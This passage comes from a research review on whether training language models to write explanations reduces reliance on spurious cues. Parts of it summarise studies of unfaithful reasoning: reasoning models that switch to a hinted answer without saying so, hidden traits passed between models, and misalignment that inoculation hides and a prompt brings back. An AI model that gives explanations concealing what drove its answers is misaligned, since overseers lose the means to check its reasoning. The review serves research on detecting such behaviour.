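Ross and colleagues reasoned that if explanations work by regularisation, even useless ones should help. They shuffled the explanations of 1,000 SNLI examples and trained four models, with these changes in accuracy compared with training on labels alone:

| Model | Ordinary test | Edited pairs | SNLI-Hard | Hard subset by *z* | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | −4.7 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −4.4 | −0.2 |
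| GPT2-medium | −2.0 | −2.5 | −3.7 | 0.0 | +1.0 |
| BART-large | −0.6 | −2.1 | −1.8 | −2.5 | +0.9 |
| T5-large | −0.7 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −2.6 | +3.0 |

Except on HANS, shuffled explanations never helped and usually hurt, so extra text alone is not enough to help. The gap between easy and hard examples also widened in all four models, though by less than the standard error in two of them.

The HANS results are harder to interpret. T5-large gained 3.0 points with shuffled explanations and lost 1.1 with real ones. Real NLI explanations often repeat the overlapping words as if they were a reason, and shuffling would remove that encouragement to rely on overlap. But all four models scored only 51% to 55%, so shuffled explanations do little to stop models relying on word overlap.

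Kavumba and colleagues used more extreme replacements for the explanations. T0 scored 88.4% on e-SNLI without explanations and 91.6% with real ones. When sentences from a collection of books replaced the explanations, it scored 59.1% if the sentences resembled the input and 0.04% if they did not. It scored 21.0% with random characters and 0.00% with random words.

A score of zero almost certainly means that the model stopped writing valid labels. The 59.1% is an average of three runs and may not reflect moderate skill at the task, since two normal runs at 88.7% and one complete failure would also average 59.1%. These results show that the training broke down, but not whether irrelevant explanations protect against cues. Kavumba and colleagues take them as confirmation that explanations improve adversarial robustness, although they measured accuracy on ordinary e-SNLI examples.

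Wadhwa and colleagues found a similar breakdown when they replaced a growing share of the words in each explanation with a mask symbol. When the explanation came before the label, models did worse with 60% of the words masked than with no explanation. At high shares, the models wrote long runs of mask symbols and often reached the length limit. When the label came first, explanations still helped with up to 60% of the words masked.

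### Which words and which reasons help

If much of an explanation can disappear without harm, a few words may be doing most of the work. Wadhwa and colleagues looked for them with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each word of the explanation contributes to a model's answer. They kept only the highest-scoring words and placed them after the label. Averaged over three models and three datasets, the results were:

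| Text after the label | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.9% |
| Full explanation | 73.2% |
| Highest-scoring words, in order | 74.2% |
| Highest-scoring words, shuffled | 73.8% |
| Words chosen with Word2Vec, a word-similarity method | 64.8% |

A few relevant keywords, in any order, improved accuracy as much as a full explanation, while irrelevant words gave no improvement. Both conditions add words to the target, so this is good evidence that explanations help because their content is relevant, not because the extra words act as regularisation. It also suggests that the student models were not learning to reason in sentences. However, the tests measured ordinary accuracy, and nobody seems to have tested keywords against a planted cue. That experiment would be useful because keywords would be cheaper to collect than explanations.

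The kind of explanation also matters. Ross and colleagues compared three kinds from ECQA, a set of human explanations for CommonsenseQA. In one question, about where you would get a dog if you do not have one, the answer is a pet store. The positive explanation is that pet stores sell animals. The negative explanation rules out the alternatives, for instance because dogs in a park are strays and a rug is a floor covering. A free-flow explanation combines the two. The table shows the change in accuracy on the ordinary test set after training on 1,000 questions.

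| Model | Positive | Free-flow | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 0.0 | −1.4 | −3.5 |
| BART-large | +2.2 | −2.3 | −4.1 |
| T5-large | +1.2 | +1.0 | −1.1 |
| GPT2-medium | +2.3 | +2.6 | +0.9 |

Negative explanations were the least useful for every model, though GPT2-medium still gained a little from them. Ross and colleagues suggest that positive explanations help most because they stay closest to the topic of the right answer. A negative explanation makes the model write mostly about wrong answers, such as pavements, neighbours and rugs.

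Length is another possible reason, since negative explanations average 60 tokens and positive ones 29. Ross and colleagues tried to rule this out by cutting the longer explanations to 96 tokens, and the pattern remained. But with an average of 60, most negative explanations were probably under that limit already and stayed about twice as long as the positive ones. Cutting them to 29 tokens would be a fairer test.

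### Choosing between features that always coincide

The clearest evidence for relevance comes from outside language modelling. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train agents to pick the odd one out among objects in a simulated room (*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*). During training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture. An agent could earn the full reward by attending to any of the three, just as GPT-3 could fit the skewed SBIC data using either the username or the content of the post.

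Some agents also learned to predict explanations that mentioned only one feature, such as shape. The rewards were the same in every condition. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape, and so on, so the agent's choice revealed which feature it used. Agents trained without explanations favoured colour, the easiest feature to detect. Agents trained with explanations chose according to the explained feature more than 85% of the time, whichever feature it was.

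The agents predicted explanations through a separate output and did not use them to choose an object, so the explanations can't have helped by serving as a step in computing the choice. Regularisation can't explain the result either, because explanations of colour and of shape led to different choices. In related tasks, Lampinen and colleagues found that completely irrelevant explanations did not help. Giving agents the explanations as input, instead of training the agents to predict them, did not help either, perhaps because an agent can ignore an input.

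It is hard to generalize from these agents to finetuned language models. The agents learned from images and had no prior knowledge of language. A program wrote their explanations, and each one explicitly named the right feature, whereas a person explaining why a post is offensive may be vaguer. Each condition also had only three training runs, though the effects were large.

### A change in the training text, not in the model

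Kavumba and colleagues argue for a different account, in which explanations weaken the association between single words and labels. They measure the association of an input word *w* with a label *l* by positive pointwise mutual information:

PPMI(*w*, *l*) = max(log [*p*(*w*, *l*) / (*p*(*w*) *p*(*l*))], 0)

The association between a word and a label is zero when they occur together no more often than chance would predict. In one example, the association of "frowning" with *contradiction* is 0.1 in the label-only training data and about 0 in the data with explanations.

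This statistic describes the training text and doesn't measure what any model does. It is also hard to see why adding an explanation to the output would change it. The word "frowning" still appears just as often in examples labelled *contradiction*, so it remains just as useful for predicting the label.

The drop may come from how they count. Their figure pairs "frowning" with every word of the output, and they add 100 to each count to keep rare words from dominating. Labels alone give only three possible pairings, but explanations give thousands, so the added hundreds can swamp the real counts and push every association towards zero. If so, the drop would also appear with random explanations, which would be easy to check.

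### Does the model use what it has written?

When a model writes its explanation before its answer, the simplest way to test whether the answer depends on the explanation is to change the explanation and see whether the answer changes. Ludan and colleagues did not try this, but Zhang and colleagues tested four finetuned models on four-option questions by giving each model the reasoning it had written for a different question.

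| Model | Accuracy with its own reasoning | With another question's reasoning | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% | 43.4% | 52.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% | 25.3% | 73.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% | 37.3% | 62.3% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% | 23.7% | 74.9% |

The written text clearly affects the answer, but these figures don't show that the models followed its reasoning. A model that simply copied the answer letter from the borrowed text would have an accuracy of about 25% and change about 75% of its answers, and Llama 2 and Falcon come very close to both numbers. Removing the stated answer from the text before swapping would distinguish copying the letter from following the reasoning.

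Other experiments suggest that text before the answer can help even when its content is wrong. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes, using examples in which a record of a standard algorithm's search preceded each solution. Models trained with records taken from other mazes performed about as well as those trained with the correct records, and better on unfamiliar types of maze. The position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) reports a similar result for question answering, where finetuning on incorrect steps with correct answers worked better than finetuning on correct steps.

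These results seem to contradict those of Ross and colleagues, who found that shuffled explanations did harm. One difference is that neither of these experiments planted a cue, so there was no shortcut for a fitting explanation to correct. Text before the answer may also matter because it gives a model more steps in which to compute. Wadhwa and colleagues tested this by putting meaningless placeholder tokens before GPT-2's label. Accuracy rose with up to about 11 tokens, then levelled off and declined, without ever reaching the level achieved with real explanations. The extra steps may therefore account for some, but not all, of the benefit of explaining first.

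### Does a good explanation show that the model ignored the cue?

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reflects what determined the answer. This is separate from whether the explanation affects the answer. Suppose a username leads a model to write "This post implies that women are not competent", and the model then answers "Offensive". The explanation may well have determined the label, but it is unfaithful because it leaves out the username's influence.

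Training on human explanations also teaches a model to leave cues out of its own explanations. Every explanation in the SBIC training set is about what the post implies, and none mentions its length. GPT-3's predictions still had a correlation of 0.670 with length after it was trained on these explanations with the sentence-length cue. That model's explanations would mention only the content of the post even if length had determined the answer, so a reader could not tell from the omission whether the model had used length.

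One way to test whether an explanation reflects the model's reasoning is to edit the input. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) describes a program that inserts words into an input until the model changes its answer. If the new explanation doesn't mention the inserted words, the test counts it as unfaithful. The test found such an edit for 37% to 59% of examples, depending on the model and dataset, with the lowest figure on e-SNLI. The test can wrongly fail an explanation that reflects an inserted word without repeating it. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) notes that faithfulness is hard to test because researchers usually don't know what reasoning led to a prediction.

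A correct answer does not guarantee sound reasoning either. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a model solved artificial school mathematics problems whose steps a program can check. The reasoning was invalid for 0.5% of correct answers to problems with 15 operations, 7.5% with 20 and 31.6% with 23. Training the model for twice as long made no difference.

### How a model learns to ignore its own reasoning

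Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied the problem in a task small enough to control completely. They trained tiny models on chains such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, using arithmetic that wraps around at 97. The middle expression serves as the explanation. A model can compute the answer from it or directly from the original problem. To see which the models did, the researchers replaced the 18 with a random number and checked whether the answer changed.

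In further experiments with errors added to the training data, models used the middle step when it was rarely wrong, but switched abruptly to ignoring it once its error rate passed a threshold. The threshold was higher when the original problem was more complicated, presumably because skipping the step was then harder to learn. With errors in 1% of problems and 10% of middle steps, a single model relied on the middle step early in training and ignored it by the end.

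If the same holds for ordinary language, training on explanations that often contain mistakes could teach a model to write explanations and then ignore them when it answers, and longer training could make this worse. Wang and colleagues draw similar practical lessons, but they tested only small models on arithmetic.

They also conclude that shortcuts make reasoning less faithful, but their evidence for this is weaker. In a version that wraps around at 38, the middle step has the form *d* × *c*, and the "shortcut" problems are those where *c* is 0, 2 or 19. The answer is then often 0 whatever the value of *d*. This also undermines the test, because when *c* is 0, changing *d* can't change the right answer, so even a perfectly faithful model would keep its answer. When *c* is 19, it would do so half the time, and when *c* is 2, about one time in 19. Averaged over the three values, a faithful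 model would keep its answer on about 52% of the shortcut problems and look unfaithful. (The paper's text also reverses the direction of the result by describing a lower rate of unchanged answers as a sign of more skipping.) A better test would use a cue that predicts the answer without making the middle step irrelevant.

### How often reasoning models mention a cue

Current reasoning models write at length before answering, and several groups have measured how often that text mentions the influence of a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. A judge model decided whether the reasoning included a statement that the answer depended on the hint. A second method searched the reasoning for key phrases and sent unclear cases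 to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the judge | According to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained the answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

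Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases according to the judge and 82.6% according to the second method. The judge's figures ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were barely related to model size. The two methods' results differed most for the professor hint, probably because a model can mention the professor's opinion without admitting that it relied on that opinion.

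How often a model acknowledges hints also depends heavily on their wording, so no single percentage describes how faithful it is. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's evaluation, but only 39% in an earlier evaluation Young cites, which used less explicit hints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time in that earlier evaluation.

Models often didn't mention the hint in their final answers. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned it, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Reading the reasoning as well as the explanation in the final answer is therefore more likely to reveal a cue than reading the explanation alone.

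Models can probably acknowledge hints in a prompt more easily than cues learned in training. A model can quote a professor's opinion from the prompt, but sentence length or an embedding cluster may influence its answer without ever appearing as a reason. Young also cites a finding that a model mentioned hints less than 2% of the time after reinforcement learning had increased its use of them. That case is closer to a finetuned model that has learned a shortcut.

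An explanation that cites the cue is good evidence that the model relies on it, but one that omits the cue is only weak evidence that the model doesn't, and almost no evidence if the model learned from human explanations that never mention the cue. Changing the input is a more reliable test, for example by adding a username to harmless posts and counting how many the model then labels "offensive". Unlike the training method, this test requires someone to suspect the username first.

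## Replacing human explanations with model-written ones

Most datasets have labels but no explanations, and few trainers would pay people to write a thousand explanations for every new task. Ludan and colleagues therefore had GPT-3 write them. On the two datasets they tested, its explanations worked nearly as well as human ones. Later experiments with model-written explanations have had more mixed results, but hardly any of them planted a spurious cue in the training data.

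### Growing a training set from ten explanations

The procedure, which Ludan and colleagues call bootstrapping, needs only ten human explanations:

1. Put ten training examples in a pool, with their labels and human explanations.
2. Draw ten examples from the pool and show them to davinci, followed by a new training example and its correct label. Davinci writes an explanation for the new example.
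3. Add the new example and its explanation to the pool.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until every training example has an explanation.

They set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to 0.9 so that the explanations would vary. They then finetuned davinci, the same model that had written the explanations, on the resulting data.

Human explanations soon become rare in the prompts. When the pool holds *n* examples, each has a 10/*n* chance of appearing in the next prompt, so a prompt contains 100/*n* human explanations on average. For a training set of 1,000, that number falls from ten at the start to one when the pool reaches 100, and to 0.1 near the end. The average over the whole process is about 0.5, so davinci mostly imitated its own earlier output.

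The table compares both kinds of explanation with standard finetuning, averaged over the four general cues.

| Dataset | Accuracy gain, human | Accuracy gain, bootstrapped | Reduction in correlation, human | Reduction in correlation, bootstrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREAK | 10.0 points | 8.3 points | 0.308 | 0.347 |
| e-SNLI | 13.1 points | 10.1 points | 0.316 | 0.223 |

Bootstrapped explanations kept about 80% of the accuracy gain. The remaining gaps of 1.7 and 3.0 points could easily be noise, since two reports of the same condition differed by more than that for a single cue on e-SNLI. The gains are also well above the 2.85 points from swapped explanations, so davinci must have written explanations that fitted its inputs reasonably well.

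On CREAK, bootstrapped explanations reduced the correlation between the model's predictions and the cue more than human explanations did, but they gave lower accuracy. The bootstrapped explanations may have caused more errors unrelated to the cue. Alternatively, one of the four correlations may have been negative, which would lower the average without making the model more robust.

The experiment covered only CREAK and e-SNLI, the two datasets where human explanations had helped most. It still relied on people for the ten seed explanations, and it gave davinci the right answer each time. The published chart omits results for training without a cue, so it doesn't show whether bootstrapped explanations lower accuracy on ordinary data more than human ones do.

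SBIC would have been a useful third dataset. Its inoffensive posts all share one explanation, which may be why explanation-based finetuning did so little there to reduce reliance on usernames. A model could cheaply write a separate explanation for each post, but somebody would first have to rewrite the seed examples, or the model would probably copy the shared explanation.

### How the writing can go wrong

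A model that is given the label before it writes an explanation only has to make that label sound right. For the false claim that the kidney is the central organ for circulating blood, davinci could write that the kidney is not the central organ for circulating blood. This is true, but it adds nothing to the label. A model finetuned on such explanations can produce them by predicting the label first, perhaps from the spurious cue, and then copying the claim with "not" in it. If the label is wrong, the model writing the explanation may justify it just as fluently.

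Mistakes can also spread through the pool. The first explanation that davinci writes appears in about 46 later prompts on average, nearly as many as each human seed. An explanation written when the pool is half full appears in only about seven. A trainer with time to check only a few explanations should therefore check the earliest ones.

Noise seems to limit how much model-written text is useful. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022), models received generated explanations along with commonsense questions. Performance improved as the share of training questions with these explanations grew from 5% to 30%, but then stopped improving, which the paper attributes to noise. Human raters also found that the generated explanations supplied background knowledge less often than human-written ones.

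The model that writes the explanations may rely on the same shortcut they are supposed to correct. When the training set is skewed, the label of every example in the prompt matches the cue. Davinci is unlikely to write that a claim is true because it is long, but it might well write that a hypothesis contradicts the premise because it contains "not". The risk is therefore greatest for cues that sound like reasons, and an explanation that cites such a cue would teach the student model the shortcut directly.

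### Comparisons on the same tasks

Most later studies comparing human and model-written explanations put them in the model's input instead of training the model to write them. In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025) finetuned four BERT-type classifiers on inputs with and without explanations. They used 840 examples from e-SNLI and 750 from HealthFC, a set of health claims with medical evidence. The table shows the average accuracy gain from adding explanations.

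| Dataset | Human explanations | Model-written explanations, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | +29 points | +8 to +19 points |
| HealthFC | +3 points | +4 to +7 points |

The large advantage of human-written explanations on e-SNLI probably comes from leaked labels. Dhaini and colleagues told the four writing models not to reveal or hint at the label, but the e-SNLI crowd workers had no such instruction, and phrases such as "cannot be" in their explanations often reveal it. The classifiers also received the explanations at test time, whereas a model finetuned to explain has to write its own. The experiment therefore measures how much an explanation reveals about the label, which is a poor guide to how well it would work as a training target.

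*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations in prompts, without finetuning. Each prompt contained six worked examples, and the figures are averages over four models with at least 7 billion parameters.

| Explanations in the prompt | e-SNLI | ECQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 79.1% |
| Human | 72.6% | 77.3% |
| Written by GPT-4o-mini | 70.1% | 79.9% |
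| Written by o3-mini | 60.8% | 78.0% |
| Written by the tested model | 71.1% | 75.3% |

Human explanations did best on e-SNLI and GPT-4o-mini's on ECQA, but neither beat a prompt without explanations by as much as a point. The more striking result is that explanations from o3-mini, a reasoning model, lowered accuracy on e-SNLI by more than 11 points. A more capable writer doesn't necessarily produce more useful explanations. (On three other classification tasks, explanations from both models improved accuracy, often by a lot.)

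*Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is more relevant to shortcuts because it uses eight adversarial test sets, including HANS and ANLI. It also puts explanations in prompts without finetuning. ChatGPT wrote one set of explanations without examples and another with two or three human-written examples, and it was given the labels both times. The averages below also include two ordinary test sets.

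| Model | No explanations | Human | ChatGPT without examples | ChatGPT with human examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.3% | 53.5% | 46.4% | 57.1% |
| Zephyr 7B | 59.8% | 59.3% | 58.1% | 65.5% |
| Vicuna 30B | 61.4% | 59.8% | 58.8% | 65.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 60.3% | 57.7% | 48.1% | 63.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 62.4% | 66.2% | 66.0% | 69.7% |

ChatGPT's explanations were the best when it had human examples to imitate, but without those examples they were the worst for every model. Human explanations on their own helped only two of the five models. These results support using human seeds in bootstrapping, at least for prompts.

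The difference seems to be mostly stylistic. Without examples, ChatGPT wrote long explanations. When He and colleagues asked it for shorter ones, Mistral's average rose from 46.4% to 56.2%, which is higher than with human explanations. The human explanations, by contrast, led models to copy the premise and hypothesis instead of explaining how they were related. This copying may be why training on e-SNLI explanations did not reliably help on HANS.

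Models shown ChatGPT's explanations then wrote their own, which He and colleagues describe as meaningful, partly because they overlapped less with the input. But one of their two examples only calls the hypothesis "a direct result of the premise" and adds that its assigned label is entailment. That sentence would fit any entailment, and the mention of an assigned label was probably picked up from explanations whose writer had been given the answer. Low overlap with the input does not indicate a good explanation if the text is equally unrelated to every input.

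Human approval is also an unreliable guide to which explanations improve accuracy. Three of four raters preferred ChatGPT's explanations to human ones, but the explanations ChatGPT wrote without examples made four of the five models less accurate.

In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, human explanations also scored higher on automatic acceptability, with 0.671 for the human-written ones in e-SNLI and 0.394 for the GPT-3-written ones in e-FEVER. But authorship can't be the only reason for the gap, because e-FEVER is also the harder dataset. Its inputs average 118 words, compared with 38 in e-SNLI, and models trained and tested on the same dataset scored 82.8 on e-SNLI and 58.9 on e-FEVER.

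### When a small model learns from a larger one

Distillation has become the most common way to train on model-written explanations. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write explanations for 18 tasks, with 20,000 training examples per task, and finetuned LLaMA-2-7B to write the explanation before the answer. Compared with training on labels alone, accuracy fell on 11 of the 18 tasks but rose by more than 40 points on all four sets of mathematics problems.

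Accuracy still fell on some tasks when stronger models, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct or GPT-4o-mini, wrote the explanations. Varying the prompts, learning rate and length of training did not change which tasks benefited.

Zhu and colleagues relate the gain to task difficulty, measured by the accuracy that label-only training reached. Their published equation predicts a gain of 140 points on a task with 90% accuracy, so it must be missing a minus sign. With accuracies written as fractions, the corrected version is

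gain = 0.673 − 0.803 × label-only accuracy

By this estimate, explanations help when label-only accuracy is below about 84%. However, label-only accuracy is itself part of the gain, so some negative slope would appear even if difficulty played no role. Adding it to both sides gives

accuracy with explanations = 0.673 + 0.197 × label-only accuracy

A task with 30% label-only accuracy would reach about 73% with explanations, and one with 90% would fall to about 85%. Training on explanations apparently brought most tasks to a similar accuracy, so it helped only those that had started lower.

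To find out why accuracy fell, Zhu and colleagues replaced the explanations with meaningless placeholders of the same length. This removed the losses, so the harm came from the content of the explanations. They then examined 100 questions that only the label-trained model had answered correctly. The model trained on explanations gave an illogical explanation in 57 cases, a trivial one in 23 and an off-topic one in 18, and in the other 2 its answer contradicted its explanation. The errors therefore nearly always began in the explanation and carried over to the answer. Putting the label first might have prevented many of them, as it did in other distillation experiments, but Zhu and colleagues only tested putting the explanation first.

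In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025) address the opposite failure, in which the student ignores its explanation. They argue that if a training explanation doesn't support its answer, the student learns to go straight from question to answer. They call this link spurious, but they use the term differently from this report, because a student that skips the explanation may still rely on exactly the right features, as a good label-only classifier does.

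The remedy, CoPeD, has two parts. In the first, the larger model writes a correct and an incorrect explanation for each question, and the student learns two tasks from them. In one task, the student writes the correct explanation, states that it is right, and gives the answer. In the other, it receives the incorrect explanation, marked as wrong, and corrects it.

Second, CoPeD gives less weight to unreliable training examples. Let *L*ᵣ be the loss on an example's explanation and *L*ₐ the loss on its answer. The weight is proportional to

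exp[−(*L*ᵣ + *L*ₐ + |*L*ᵣ − *L*ₐ|) / τ]

where τ controls how strongly the weights differ. The sum in the brackets always equals twice the larger of the two losses, so an example loses weight if either its explanation or its answer is hard to predict. With τ = 5, the best value in their tests, an example whose larger loss is 1 higher than another's gets about two thirds of the other's weight.

The table shows accuracy for LLaMA2-7B after training on explanations from GPT-3.5. CasCoD is an earlier method that trains the explanation and the answer in two separate steps.

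| Test | Ordinary distillation | CasCoD | CoPeD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (used in training) | 58.5% | 60.2% | 69.8% |
| BIG-Bench Sub | 29.5% | 37.2% | 39.5% |
| AGIEval | 24.2% | 28.6% | 31.7% |
| ARC-Easy | 61.8% | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 47.3% | 52.4% | 52.3% |

CoPeD clearly beats ordinary distillation. Its lead over CasCoD is 9.6 points on the tasks used in training but only 1.3 on average on the other four tests. If CoPeD helped mainly by removing shortcuts, one would expect its lead to be larger on unfamiliar data. With Mistral-7B as the student, CasCoD was slightly ahead on average.

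The students' explanations improved with CoPeD. Two language models judged that the explanation supported the student's own answer in 81.2% of cases, compared with 74.2% for ordinary distillation. Xie and colleagues call this faithfulness, but it measures only whether the explanation and answer agree.

CoPeD's weighting could even strengthen a shortcut. It weights all examples equally at first, which gives the model time to pick up a cue, and then reduces the weight of examples with high answer loss. Once the model follows the cue, the loss is highest on examples that break the pattern, which are the ones it most needs to learn from. Nobody has tested this with a planted cue, and the problem would not arise with a perfect cue because no examples would break the pattern.

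### Filtering out bad explanations

The simplest quality filter has the explanation-writing model answer each question and keeps only explanations that lead to the correct answer. Zhu and colleagues used this filter, with up to ten attempts per question, and accuracy still fell on most tasks. The filter is particularly weak when the data contain a spurious cue. If the cue always goes with the label in the training set, a model that relies on the cue will always answer correctly, so all its explanations will pass.

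A second approach is to score the explanations. *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* describes a filter that removes training examples with an acceptability score below 0.3. With the filter, human raters scored the explanations of a T5 model trained on e-SNLI at 0.679 out of 1, up from 0.621 without it. For a T5 model trained on e-FEVER, the score rose from 0.589 to 0.611, but a model trained on randomly chosen examples scored higher, at 0.623. Such a filter can remove explanations that people would find unconvincing, but a convincing explanation may still cite a spurious cue.

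### Biases that come from the writer

In bootstrapping, a model is finetuned on explanations it wrote itself, so they can strengthen its existing biases but are unlikely to add new ones. When a different model writes the explanations, it can also pass on its own biases. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) examines models finetuned on mixtures of real and model-written data, covering six types of bias and ten tasks. The inherited biases lowered performance on tasks directly related to them. Each of the three attempted remedies worked for only some tasks and biases.

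Some traits may pass to the student without appearing in the text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an effect that other researchers had reported a year earlier. They told a model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model, finetuned only on those numbers, sometimes began to name the cat as its favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also occurred in small open models. The paper attributes it to LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. If so, full finetuning may avoid the problem, but filtering the explanations by their content would not.

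Neither of these experiments involved explanations, so they show only that such transmission is possible. A direct test would start with a model with a known shortcut, such as one finetuned on the skewed SBIC data. That model would write explanations for ordinary posts with correct labels, and a second model would train on them. If the second model's predictions correlated with usernames more than those of a model trained on human explanations, the shortcut would have come from the first model.

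## Comparison with other defences

Ludan and colleagues compared explanation-based finetuning only with standard finetuning, so their results can't show whether it is the best defence against spurious cues. Other defences differ mainly in where they get the information that the labels lack. Some use a description of the cue, some use data in which the cue doesn't predict the label, and some rely on people to edit or mark the examples. Others need only the labelled data.

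### When the trainer knows the cue

If a known cue has nothing to do with the task, the simplest remedy is to remove it. Tao and Shokri argue that this is more effective than penalising a model for using the cue. A trainer who knew that usernames predicted the label could delete them from every post, which would solve a problem that finetuning on explanations did not. But a trainer cannot delete sentence length, and deleting "not" from an NLI example would change its meaning.

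*Inoculation prompting* keeps the cue in the training data and instructs the model in every training prompt to follow it. In the restaurant-review experiment, Wichers and colleagues told the model during training that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment than others, then left this sentence out at test time. If the prompt already makes the model follow the cue, training does little to teach the model to follow it in general.

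Wichers and colleagues give a simplified formula for this. Let *T\** be the amount of cue-following that the training data reward, and *Tₛ* the amount that the untrained model shows when it receives the instruction. Training with the instruction then changes cue-following without the instruction by about

*k*(*T\** − *Tₛ*)

where *k* measures how well a change learned under one prompt carries over to another. If the instruction already produces all the cue-following that the data reward, the change is zero.

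The best of six instructions restored most of the accuracy lost to the cue. Instructions that named the wrong feature, such as shoe size, worked much worse, so the trainer needs to know the cue. Across the instructions tested, the effect on the model before finetuning correlated at 0.90 with the benefit afterwards, so a trainer can choose an instruction before finetuning.

Inoculation hides a shortcut more than it removes it. The inoculated model relied on the cue more than a model trained without inoculation when a test prompt told it to use the cue. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives an extreme example, using training data that can lead models to identify as Adolf Hitler. After inoculation, the rate of this behaviour was zero without a system prompt but 90% with the inoculation prompt, and close paraphrases of that prompt also brought it back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation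 After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt's effect on the model's internal state predicts such relapses better than the prompt's wording does, so a trainer can't rule out relapses by avoiding similar phrases.

*Consistency training* teaches a model to give the same answer with and without the cue. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four versions on Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The cue was a suggested answer, such as "I believe the answer is B", placed before a multiple-choice question. All four made the models follow wrong suggestions less often, but they reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much. In seven of the eight combinations of model and method, the drop in following correct suggestions was 1.10 to 1.36 times the drop in following wrong ones.

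The effect also depended on where the cue appeared. When it was at the front, as in training, all four versions removed at least 80% of harmful cue-following on the test questions, but when it came after the answer options, two of them removed only 14% to 28%.

Consistency training is therefore better suited to username cues than to negation cues. It also needs a model that answers well without the cue. A model that has learned the username rule calls every post without a username inoffensive, so training it to give the same answer when a username is added would teach it to call every post inoffensive.

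Another option is to state the intended rule in words. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, write one statement of the intended rule and one of the misleading rule for a whole task, instead of an explanation for each example. The model sees each example on its own, after the intended rule, and after the misleading rule. If the losses on the correct answer are *L*₀, *L*₊ and *L*₋, training minimises

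*L*₀ + λ(*L*₊ − γ*L*₋)

where λ and γ are weights. The minus sign penalises the model for giving the correct answer after the misleading rule.

The researchers tested this on 200 artificial problems, each of which gives the numbers *y* − 2 and *y* + 2 and has the answer *y*. Two rules fit every training item, adding 2 to the first number and subtracting 2 from the second. In the test, the rules give different answers. For 17 and 5, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B for each choice of intended rule.

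| Training | Intended rule uses the first number | Intended rule uses the second number |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 65.3% | 34.7% |
| Intended rule added to the prompt | 54.2% | 51.6% |
| All three versions, without the minus sign | 60.0% | 84.2% |
| Full method | 96.3% | 100.0% |

The gains were smaller on a more realistic task, in which the model chose a diagnosis from a written case. Some cases contained an early suggestion, which was right 70% of the time in training. When the suggestion was misleading, accuracy was 37.0% after training on answers alone and 45.2% with the full method. Adding the intended rule to the training prompts was enough to reach 43.7%, so most of the gain was possible without the more complicated loss. Even with the full method, accuracy was 23 points lower on cases with a misleading suggestion than on cases without one.

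Inoculation prompting uses the misleading rule in the opposite way, by training the model to give the rewarded answer after that rule. The version without the minus sign does this too, but it also trains on the plain examples, which probably undoes the inoculation, so that version is not a fair test of which approach works better.

### When some data lack the correlation

Ludan and colleagues describe a repair in their appendix that needs no further training. They took GPT-3 models that had learned a shortcut through standard finetuning on e-SNLI and put ten examples without the planted correlation in the prompt. Some prompts gave only the labels of these examples, and others added explanations.

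| Cue | Standard finetuning | With ten labelled examples | With ten explained examples | Explanation-based finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 69.8% | 78.4% | 72.4% | 76.2% |
| Present tense | 76.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% | 86.6% |
| Plural noun | 69.0% | 83.6% | 78.6% | 85.4% |
| Embedding cluster | 70.6% | 71.2% | 62.8% | 89.2% |
| Average | 71.4% | 79.8% | 74.4% | 84.4% |

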